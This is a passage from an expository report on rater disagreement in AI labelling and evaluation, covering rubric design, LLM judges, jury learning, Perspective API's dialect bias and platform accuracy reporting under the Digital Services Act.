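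With 50 raters per group, the 10-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so a study that compares the groups will probably find it. A model that flags 45 percent of comments is, on average, 5 points too strict for group A and 5 points too lenient for group B. These errors cancel out, so the pooled average residual is zero and doesn't reveal them. On a platform with millions of comments, a 5-point error affects many decisions.

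Yet a person's group only weakly predicts how often that person flags. A random member of group B flags more than a random member of group A only 68 percent of the time. Predicting each person's rate from their group's average instead of the overall average reduces the typical error from 15.8 to 15 points, or about 5 percent. Using demographics alone gave a similar reduction in the study by Jaggi and colleagues.

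In this example, the group average is a worse prediction than the overall average for 43 percent of people. Someone in group A who flags 65 percent of comments, for instance, is 20 points from the overall average but 25 points from their group's average.

The two lines of research answer different questions, so I think a developer should check residuals by group to see whether a model is unfair to a group on average, but should not use group membership in place of a person's own ratings. When a rater has labelled very little, the group average can still be a useful starting point, as in a multilevel model.

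### People whom a group breakdown misses

A breakdown by group works best when it also separates the material by subject. The African American pool's overall toxicity ratings were close to the control pool's, so its average residual would be small even though the pools took opposite views of some comments about race. In DICES, however, dividing the conversations by subject as well as the raters by group would leave little data in each cell, because some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than ten of the 104 raters.

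Researchers can also compare only the groups they record, and none of these studies could recruit for every characteristic that might matter, such as disability or experience of online abuse.

Quality checks can change who remains after recruitment. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits, and Goyal and colleagues accepted only people who had answered at least 75 percent of the screening questions "correctly". According to the published counts for DICES, the checks removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. Reasons for removal included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. Most of these people were probably careless, but someone who sincerely thought a chatbot's words could never be unsafe would also have given every conversation the same label.

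Finally, a group average can hide a misread rater just as a pooled average can. The tenth rater in the earlier example had a mean residual of +0.20. If she were one of 25 recruits from her community and the model matched the other 24 on every comment, the group's mean residual would be only +0.008.

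## Experiments that change the instructions, the rubric or the way votes are combined

A project can raise agreement among the same raters by rewriting its instructions or its rubric (the list of criteria that raters or model judges score). This helps a misread rater if her dissent came from a misunderstanding. If she holds a different view, the new wording may only stop her from recording it. Her residuals then shrink, even though the model predicts her views no better than before.

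### When dissent is a mistake

Raising agreement is most justified when raters apply a written rule. Suppose a forum bans abuse that targets people for belonging to a protected group, such as a religion. A rater who flags a comment for swearing at a referee has misapplied the rule, even if he finds the comment offensive. Keeping his label would teach a model to remove comments that the forum allows, and one extra sentence in the guidelines could prevent the mistake.

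*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply one view set out in the guidelines, from descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own opinions, as in a survey. A company that enforces a written policy needs prescriptive labels. It can treat disagreement as a sign that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and fix either problem. Written guidelines also let outsiders see which view a dataset contains and object to it. A researcher who wants to know how opinions of hate speech vary needs descriptive labels instead. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets that leave the choice open, because their labels neither follow one rule nor give a clear picture of people's opinions.

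To compare the approaches, 60 crowd workers in the UK were randomly assigned to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
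| Say whether it meets the criteria, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss's kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The short definition did not help, and the raters who received it disagreed about mostly the same posts as those who gave their own opinions. Detailed guidelines greatly reduced disagreement, although the choice of tweets probably exaggerates the effect. Röttger and colleagues used only tweets that had split three earlier raters two to one, so there was more disagreement to remove than in an ordinary collection.

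We can work out from the two agreement figures how often each group used the rarer label, presumably "hateful". It made up about 20 percent of judgements in the first two groups and 17 percent in the third. The guidelines therefore hardly changed how often people called a post hateful, but they got people to apply the label to the same posts.

This could happen without anyone in the third group changing their mind, because the prompt told them to disregard their feelings about the posts. A residual computed from their labels may therefore not reflect their opinions. For example, a rater might find a post about the police hateful but label it "not hateful" because the guidelines don't protect professions. A model that also answers "not hateful" has a residual of 0 against her label but would have a residual of +1 against her opinion. The 0 is the right figure if the developer claims only that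 the model follows the guidelines, but it hides a disagreement if the developer claims that the model judges hatefulness as people do. Asking each rater for both her label under the guidelines and her own opinion would show the difference.

### How far better instructions can go

Some disagreement shrinks when raters have more context, expertise or time. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) call this kind reducible in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*. For example, a rater who poses as American to get better-paid work may misunderstand American slang. Differences of opinion are irreducible because more information doesn't remove them.

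Agreement figures can't separate the two kinds of disagreement. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a project in which three raters looked for arguments with an unstated part. Their agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.018 on the first set of texts to 0.454 on the third as the team refined its guidelines. The sharpest rise came after the team narrowed the kind of content that counted, which suggests that the raters had been answering different questions. But each figure comes from a different set of texts, so the later texts may also have been easier. The team later excluded one rater whose work had been inconsistent throughout, especially towards the end of each set. That pattern suggests fatigue and is better evidence of error than disagreement alone.

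In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), the researchers similarly used about 50 trial items to find gaps in their guidelines, revised the guidelines, and then collected five labels per item. All five raters gave different labels on only about 1 percent of items, which the researchers take as a sign that unclear guidelines no longer caused much disagreement. This is a weak test, because if there were only five labels to choose from, five people guessing at random would all differ less than 4 percent of the time. A better sign is that the remaining disagreement was concentrated in particular borderline cases.

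One way to make a rule clearer is to break it into factual questions, such as whether a comment mentions a religion, and work out the verdict from the answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this changes the result, because people label things differently when asked about the facts than when asked whether the rule was broken. A model trained on the factual answers therefore makes errors when used to judge violations.

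Instructions can also lower agreement without making raters careless. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), raters scored 30 items for harm on a five-point scale, and some received instructions encouraging them to draw on their own experience. Their alpha was 0.066, compared with 0.111 for the other raters. The researchers also measured the spread of ratings using entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same rating and 2.32 bits when ratings are spread evenly over the five points. Entropy was 2.05 bits with the instructions and 1.88 bits without them. Careless work would also spread ratings out, but the raters who received the instructions did not write shorter explanations or spend less time on each item. Both alphas are very low partly because the researchers built the set of items to bring out differences in experience.

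### Labels that the other raters accept

People can give different labels without thinking anyone else is wrong. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three raters per language to judge Reddit comments in six languages. Raters who saw a toxic implication in a comment described it by answering questions such as whom it was about and whether it concerned someone's behaviour or some harm to them. Agreement on these descriptions was low, with average kappas between 0.03 and 0.36.

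The English raters then reviewed 47 comments together with each other's answers. They corrected their own slips and sorted the remaining disagreements by cause. Before the review, all three had given the same answer on 34 to 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and counted as agreement any differing answers they accepted as also correct, the figure was at least 72 percent for every question.

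One comment discussed claims that an earthquake was God's punishment for Turkey's turn towards Islam under President Erdoğan. One rater recorded harm to Muslim Turks, while the other two recorded bad behaviour by Erdoğan or his government. The raters accepted all three answers as correct. A rule such as "describe only the harm" would have made the raters agree without correcting a mistake.

The causes of disagreement varied by question. When the question was whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative, slips explained the disagreement on 21 percent of comments, and answers that were also correct explained only 2 percent. When the question was whether the implication concerned the past, present or future, slips explained 4 percent and answers that were also correct explained 38 percent. Better instructions would probably help more with the first question than with the second.

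Some residuals would also disappear if the rater saw the model's answer and could say whether she accepted it. However, people may accept an answer more readily once they know somebody else chose it. The review by Schouten and colleagues has this weakness. It also covered only comments on which the raters had already agreed about toxicity, so it can't show how many disagreements about toxicity itself would remain after raters reviewed them.

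### Getting model judges to agree

Developers often use several model judges at once and may treat disagreement among them as a sign that the rubric is unclear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clarifying such a rubric also brings the judges closer to people's judgments. Their judges were three Claude models, a small GPT-6 model and a small Gemini model.

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses.
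2. The five judges applied every clause to a set of trial items.
3. For each clause, a program calculated how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts. It selected the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half of those for any one quality, such as coherence.
4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the items that had split the judges and the reasons they gave. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

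The editor never saw human labels. As a control, Han and Kim had it rewrite the same number of clauses, chosen at random from those the program had not selected. They then compared the results on three existing collections with human ratings.

| Collection | Change in the judges' alpha | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
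| USR (chatbot conversations) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Agreement with people is measured by an F1 score for HealthBench and a rank correlation for the other two. Only the rise in alpha on SummEval met the standard the researchers had set in advance. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses left alpha there almost unchanged, so the judges' disagreements did help the editor find clauses that the judges read differently. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not rise. The 95 percent confidence interval for that change runs from −0.037 to +0.021, so a small gain or loss is possible.

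A likely reason is that the editor could detect that a clause had several readings but not which one the experts had used, so it could resolve the ambiguity in a way that suited the judges and not the experts. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide such cases. Another option is to have members of the public write the rubric. On all three collections, agreement with people was slightly lower after the targeted edits than after the random ones, though each gap could be due to chance.

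The results on the other two collections are less informative. On HealthBench, the edited clauses affected only 15 percent of the test items. The study also compares the judges with average ratings or a majority of physicians, so it cannot show whether an edit brought the judges closer to some raters and further from others. If the judges converge on a reading that some raters reject, disagreement among the judges no longer alerts the developer to those items.

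### What a shared rubric contributes

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) asked in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* how much of the agreement among model judges comes from the rubric. They varied how much of the rubric the judges shared. The judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored writing by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B on 100 tasks.

| What the judges shared | Average correlation, DeepSeek-R1 | Average correlation, Qwen3-235B |
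|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each wrote its own rubric) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The names of five qualities to score | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A complete rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The five names were content, style, structure, language and creativity. Each judge still wrote its own scoring criteria under them, but sharing the names alone raised the average correlation across the two models from about 0.24 to 0.62. Song and colleagues attribute 62 percent of the agreement to the rubric's structure because the increase of 0.38 is about 62 percent of 0.62. Sharing the rest of the rubric added little for one model and slightly lowered the correlation for the other.

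An experiment on two models' writing is too narrow to support the researchers' conclusion that most agreement reported in the field is an artefact of shared rubrics. Judges that choose their own criteria may be scoring different things, so a low correlation between them doesn't mean they would disagree about any particular quality. The study also has no human ratings, so it can't establish which rubric gives better scores.

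Song and colleagues report a case in which lower agreement went with better judgement. Models judged an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China, where a 2021 policy had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren. With an ordinary rubric, Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and neither mentioned the ban. The researchers then had each judge recall relevant knowledge and write its own rubric before scoring. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 because of the policy and errors in the financial projections, and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini stayed at 9.9. A developer who looked only at agreement would have preferred the ordinary rubric.

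### The same criteria, opposite verdicts

People who agree on every criterion can still choose different winners, because a rubric may not specify how much each criterion counts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two replies to a question about how to get to a campus. In a simplified version with two criteria, reply A covers the options and their costs, while reply B briefly recommends one option.

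| | Covers the options | Is brief | Score if coverage counts for 70% | Score if brevity counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Reply B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If coverage has weight $w$ and brevity has weight $1-w$, then

$$\text{A's lead over B} = w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$$

A wins if $w$ is above one half and B wins if it is below. Both weightings in the table satisfy a rubric that only requires considering coverage and brevity, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

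Suppose two raters use these two weightings, and their criteria conflict in this way on 20 percent of reply pairs. The raters give identical scores on each criterion and agree on 80 percent of the verdicts. A model judge that favours coverage matches the first rater every time but is wrong about the second rater on every conflict, always in favour of the reply that covers more. Clarifying the definition of "brief" would not help the second rater, because she already shares it.

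Model judges often choose how to weight criteria without being asked to. In one test by Pan and colleagues, six language models with no step-by-step reasoning were told which of two replies was better on each of five criteria. They were instructed to declare no winner if the criteria conflicted, but they picked one in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 conflicts. The researchers then swapped the order of the replies. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same reply both times, that reply had won on more criteria, although the instructions had ruled out majority voting.

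Models that reasoned first broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a weighting that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol read the replies themselves under a rubric with no rule for conflicts, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off it had assumed.

People also differ in how they score each criterion. In MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between AI responses, four people judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues predicted each person's overall preference with a rule that picks a response only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule makes no prediction when criteria conflict, so it doesn't need to weight them.

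When the rule used a rater's own scores on the three criteria, it contradicted that rater's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6 percent). When the researchers replaced those scores with the average of the other three raters' scores and changed nothing else, the rule contradicted the rater in 780 comparisons (28.8 percent). Using one other person's scores instead of the average had much the same effect, raising the share from 0.6 to 29.9 percent on a smaller set of 2,175 comparisons, so averaging did not cause the increase.

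A group can accept the same three criteria, and a rule that fits nearly all of their preferences, and still often disagree about which response is more helpful or truthful. Across all the comparisons the researchers tested, using a rater's own scores gave fewer errors for 73 of the 80 raters and the same number for the other seven.

The 0.6 percent probably makes people look more consistent than they are, because someone who has already decided that a response is better may score it higher on every criterion. Some of the 28.8 percent must also come from careless scoring by the other raters. That figure pools all 80 people, so finding misread raters would require comparing each person's scores with the others' on each criterion, for example to see whether someone regularly finds responses more harmful than other raters do.

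A few earlier choices can partly reveal a person's weights. Pan and colleagues used up to four of each rater's past choices between responses with conflicting scores to rule out weights that would have predicted the wrong choice. The remaining weights predicted a choice in 110 new conflicts. Of the 106 where the rater had a clear preference, the prediction was wrong in 16 (15 percent). For two of the 80 raters, no fixed weights could explain even those few past choices.

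### Choosing who votes

A developer can keep raters' disagreement and change how their votes are combined, instead of asking them to agree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose opinions count.

1. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a new comment. It uses the text, the groups the rater belongs to and the rater's own past ratings.
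2. The developer fills a jury of, say, twelve seats by describing who should sit in each one, such as a Black woman or a conservative man.
3. The system randomly draws a rater from the dataset who fits each description, predicts all twelve ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

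The way a developer allocates jury seats can reverse the verdict. Suppose members of a religious community would rate a comment about them 2, everyone else would rate it 0, and the community makes up a tenth of the raters. The average over all raters is 0.2, so the comment is judged not toxic. If the developer reserves six of the twelve seats for the community, the average is 1.0 and the comment is judged toxic. When the same cut-off is applied to individual ratings, the community's residuals fall from +1 to 0 and everyone else's fall from 0 to −1. The seat allocation therefore changes which group the system disagrees with, and the developer has to make that choice openly.

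Gordon, Patel and colleagues recruited 18 moderators from Reddit and the chat platform Discord to choose juries, and could analyse the juries of 16. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. On average, the juries reversed 13.6 percent of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Raters disagreed more about the comments whose labels changed, with pairs disagreeing 46.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for the other comments.

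The 13.6 percent reflects two changes, because the jury system uses a different prediction model as well as different voters. When predicting the average rating from panels of ten existing raters, the jury system had a typical error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Some decisions would therefore probably change even if the jury had the same make-up as the dataset. Comparing each moderator's jury with one that matches the dataset would isolate the effect of the voters.

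Predicting people individually also narrowed the gap between groups. The ordinary classifier's typical error was 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, whereas the jury system's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. A version that used only the raters' groups had an overall error of 0.81, against 0.61 for the full system, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals.

A jury still produces a single verdict, and a developer can leave a group off the jury by accident or on purpose. As a partial check, Gordon and colleagues describe a search for the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse its decision. The system also shows each juror's predicted rating, so a developer can see whom a verdict overrules if the predictions for those people are accurate.

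## Accuracy figures in deployed content moderation

A jury system requires the developer to choose openly whose opinions count. Large platforms usually make that choice through their written policy and the checks behind their published accuracy figure, and most users never see it.

### How a platform counts its errors

To calculate accuracy, platforms usually start with rule-based labelling, in which reviewers apply a written policy to individual posts and are supposed to set their own opinions aside. A model learns from their decisions and removes posts automatically. Auditors then re-check a sample of the removals against the same policy, and the platform reports the share they uphold. It may also count each successful appeal as an error.

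Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in a month, users appeal 5,000 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 1,000. If every other removal counts as correct, accuracy is 99 percent. But one in five appeals succeeded. If the unappealed removals were wrong equally often, accuracy would be 80 percent. The true figure is probably in between, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

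Suppose that 500 of the removed posts are friendly greetings containing a reclaimed slur, which the policy allows, and that none of the writers appeals. The appeals data would not show these errors. A random audit of 1,000 removals would include about five of the greetings. An auditor who knows the usage would mark those removals as mistakes, lowering measured accuracy by half a percentage point, but one who reads the word as an insult would mark them as correct.

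An appeal is also of little use to someone who disagrees with the policy itself, because whoever decides the appeal applies the same policy. Reporting a post is similarly of little use to a reader who finds it hateful when the system leaves it up. Her residual is +1, but a figure based on removals doesn't cover that post. If she reports it and a reviewer decides that the policy allows it, the platform records a correct decision.

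Outside reviewers often disagree with platforms. In the EU, users can take a dispute to an independent settlement body. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved. People pursue only the decisions they feel strongly about, so this figure can't be applied to ordinary removals. The European Commission's *First results published under revised code* describes a monitoring exercise in which expert organisations reported suspected hate speech to platforms. Every platform covered except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, though many of the errors seem to have been reports sent through the wrong channel.

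### What a Perspective score means

Perspective API is better documented than most platforms' internal systems. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. More than 1,000 partners, including the *New York Times*, have used it almost two billion times a day, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

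According to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation published by the moderation tool ModsysML, between three and ten crowd workers judged each training comment, and its label was the share who called it toxic. Six votes out of ten give a label of 0.6, whoever cast them. In the earlier ten-rater example, the 40 comments about the tenth rater's community would each have a label of 0.1. A model that learned the labels perfectly would give them the same score, far below the thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 that the documentation suggests for studying harassment.

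The raters may also have applied a different standard from Jigsaw's definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the labelling scheme let raters call a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, whereas the definition requires both. They add that Jigsaw did not document who the raters were. Jigsaw did release the individual labels for Civil Comments, and Goyal and colleagues' three rater pools later relabelled some of those comments. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw suggested that weighting raters by expertise or background could improve accuracy but left this to future work.

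According to Jigsaw's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. If 0.8 is the right probability for that even mix, the odds that the comment is toxic are 4 to 1. On an otherwise similar forum where only 5 percent of comments are toxic, the odds for a comment with the same score are 19 times lower, which gives a probability of about 17 percent.

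A middling score can also mean either that people would disagree about the comment or that the model is unsure, and the documentation uses both readings. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, propose predicting toxicity and rater disagreement separately, so that moderators can review the comments likely to divide people. Their model predicts how much raters will disagree, but not which raters will dissent.

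*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective with individuals' judgements. Participants disagreed in some way on 85 percent of the comments. Tuning Perspective to each person raised its accuracy by an average of 86 percent in relative terms, which strongly suggests that a single score fitted many participants poorly.

### Higher scores for African American English

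African American English (AAE) is a dialect that many African Americans use. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and an AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 0.95. In two collections of tweets assembled to study abuse, AAE wording had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with Perspective's toxicity score. The correlation was only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets, so how researchers collected the abuse-study tweets probably explains part of the stronger link.

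Sap and colleagues also trained their own classifiers. The results for one of them show that accuracy figures can mislead even when a developer breaks them down by dialect.

| Tweets | Accuracy | Non-offensive tweets that the classifier called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |

Raters had labelled the great majority of the AAE tweets offensive. Even if all of the classifier's errors on AAE tweets were false alarms, at most 12 percent of those tweets could have been non-offensive (the error rate of 0.057 divided by the false alarm rate of 0.463). The classifier could therefore be right most of the time by flagging nearly everything, so its higher accuracy on AAE tweets doesn't show that it works better for AAE.

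The labels themselves may have been too harsh. In a separate experiment, 42.5 percent of judgements called a tweet in African American English offensive to someone. When the instructions identified the dialect, the figure fell to 33.1 percent. A classifier that copies the harsher labels is still scored as accurate. But the instructions that identified the dialect also told raters that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, so some raters may have been following that hint rather than changing their minds.

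Jigsaw's best-documented fixes addressed a different fault, in which comments received high toxicity scores just for naming an identity. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the training labels were correct, but most of the comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to associate those terms with toxicity. Jigsaw mainly responded by adding training examples that weakened this association.

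Lees, Sorensen and colleagues used the same technique for a multilingual model in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022). On Civil Comments, a small version was 94.2 percent accurate overall and 82.6 percent on the worst of eight identity groups, compared with 92.2 and 56.0 percent for an older model. These groups are people mentioned in the comments rather than people who rate them, so the test can't identify misread raters. Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten new languages and at first kept the existing models for languages it already served, including English.

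Dialect still affected scores after that. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. Both scores are below a threshold of 0.7, but a sentence about friends on a porch rose from 0.24 to 0.79 when the researchers rewrote it in AAE with a reclaimed slur.

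### One service, several accuracy figures

The audit in *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested Perspective on four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 87.8% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | 70.6% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| ToxiGen (partly machine-written, implicit hate) | 61.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
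| SBIC (stereotypes and implicit hate) | 60.1% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which is labelled under Jigsaw's own scheme. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a good result on such data shows that a system follows the scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity. Accuracy was almost the same on ToxiGen and SBIC, but nearly every error on ToxiGen was too lenient, while more than a quarter of those on SBIC were too harsh.

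Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers, so these figures describe only whichever version the auditors happened to test. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which rescoring one collection of prompts with a later version changed about 10,000 from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to calculate residuals against those scores for datasets that identify who gave each label.

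### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that moderate automatically to publish indicators of their systems' accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states. These platforms report every six months, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) gave them a common template from the second half of 2025. Neither article requires platforms to find out whether users agree with their decisions.

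TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025 with 99.2 percent accuracy. If the accuracy figure covers all the removals, about 220,000 were mistakes. The trade publication Global Dating Insights reports that in the second half of the year, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of those decisions.

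TikTok's moderation error rate seems to have tripled, from 0.8 to 2.4 percent, but the two figures may not be comparable. The first describes its moderation systems in general, while the second covers only automated decisions and comes from a report that counted comments for the first time.

Outsiders have reason to be cautious about platforms' own numbers. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight large platforms filed under the new template and found data-quality problems in all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google said that privacy protections limit its ability to recognise one person on several devices, although the figures were for signed-in users.

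An accuracy figure is much harder to check than a user count, which anyone can compare with a population. These platforms sent 630 million records to the EU's public database of moderation decisions in six months. The records give the grounds for each decision but don't identify the post, so researchers can't sample the posts and judge for themselves.

### What a breakdown by language leaves pooled

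Separate figures for each language can expose faults. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. A moderator who relied on its scores would act on about four times as many tweets in German as when the same tweets were translated into English. If German speakers audited those decisions, the accuracy figure for German would drop, even if the average over all languages barely moved.

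This works only if speakers of the language supply the judgements. For languages with little forum data, Jigsaw machine-translated English comments and kept their labels. Testing a model on such data would measure how well it matches the judgements of people who read the English originals.

The accuracy figure for a language also pools everyone who writes in it. Suppose 5 percent of the English posts that a platform removes are in a minority dialect, and 80 percent of those removals are correct, compared with 99 percent of the others. Accuracy for English would still be 98 percent. Adding a figure for the dialect would help, but the results from Sap and colleagues suggest that it should be the share of acceptable posts that the system removes, not accuracy. Even that figure would average over people who disagree with one another. The required breakdown does not cover languages that are not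 official in any member state, such as Arabic.

### How Community Notes models each rater

Community Notes, on the social network X, estimates something about every rater. Contributors write notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The core of X's published algorithm predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

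$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the general mean.
- $i_u$ is the rater term, which is high for people who rate most notes generously. It does the same job as severity in a Rasch model, with the sign reversed.
- $i_n$ is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note once the other terms have taken their share.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

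The algorithm estimates the viewpoint factors from the pattern of ratings, so raters don't have to declare their politics. X then decides whether to show a note based mainly on its note term, for which the standard threshold is 0.40. In an example with two notes, the general mean is 0.3 and the rater terms are zero.

| | Note term | Viewpoint factor | Predicted rating from viewpoint +1 | Predicted rating from viewpoint −1 |
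|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

If 90 percent of the raters have viewpoint +1, note B's average rating is 0.72, not far below note A's 0.80, but only note A passes the threshold.

Raters from one side can't easily give a note a high score by themselves. The algorithm penalises large values five times as heavily in the note term as in the viewpoint factor. Suppose everyone who rates a note has viewpoint +1 and rates it 0.5 above the mean. If the raters' own values stay fixed, the algorithm keeps the penalty lowest by attributing about 0.42 of the 0.5 to viewpoint and 0.08 to the note. For the note term to rise much further, people with viewpoint −1 have to rate the note highly too, because a shared viewpoint can't explain support from both sides.

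Adjusted residuals from this model account for viewpoint as well as the rater's generosity and the note's helpfulness. X publishes the ratings under anonymous identifiers, so outsiders can calculate these residuals for each rater. They can't do this from the accuracy figures in transparency reports.

A single viewpoint dimension suits people whose disagreements follow the main divide among raters, but it fits badly for someone who sides with the +1 camp on immigration and the −1 camp on foreign policy. If she rates equal numbers of notes like note B on both subjects, her estimated factor will be close to zero and the model will predict 0.4 for all of them. Her ratings will average 0.8 on immigration and 0 on foreign policy, so her average residuals of +0.4 and −0.4 will cancel out. People who disagree mainly about religion or a regional conflict can have the same problem, because the dimension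 follows whichever divide explains the most ratings.

After its first run, an early published version of the algorithm dropped contributors whose ratings too often conflicted with the notes' resulting status, then estimated everything again. Like Aroyo and Welty's filter, this step can exclude a contributor who rates consistently but whose views do not lie along the main divide.

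## How alignment evaluations check their judges against people

Community Notes collects human ratings for every note. Developers who test AI models usually can't do this for every response, because each new model writes thousands of them and human grading is slow and expensive. Instead, people grade a sample, and the developers check a model judge against those grades before letting it grade everything else. A judge that misreads a rater in the sample will probably keep misreading her later, when there are no human grades to reveal the problem.

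### Where raters drop out of the record

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, describe the usual procedure.

1. Several people rate each item in a sample.
2. The developer merges their ratings into one label per item.
3. The judge rates the same items, and the developer calculates how often it matches the merged labels.
4. If the match is good enough, the judge rates the responses of every model under test.

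Step 2 removes the raters' identities. In the ten-rater example, a judge that copies the majority scores 100 percent at step 3. Suppose the developer uses this judge to compare two chatbots on 200 replies each. The judge finds 20 toxic replies from chatbot A and 24 from chatbot B, so A looks better. The tenth rater would object to all of these, plus another 15 from A and 5 from B that concern her community. She would count 35 toxic replies from A and 29 from B, so B looks better to her.

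Some information is lost before the ratings are merged, because raters usually have to pick one answer even when they find several reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this situation rating indeterminacy. A residual can then appear even though the rater would accept the judge's answer, as with the ToxiREX comments.

### How CoVal turns opinions into a score

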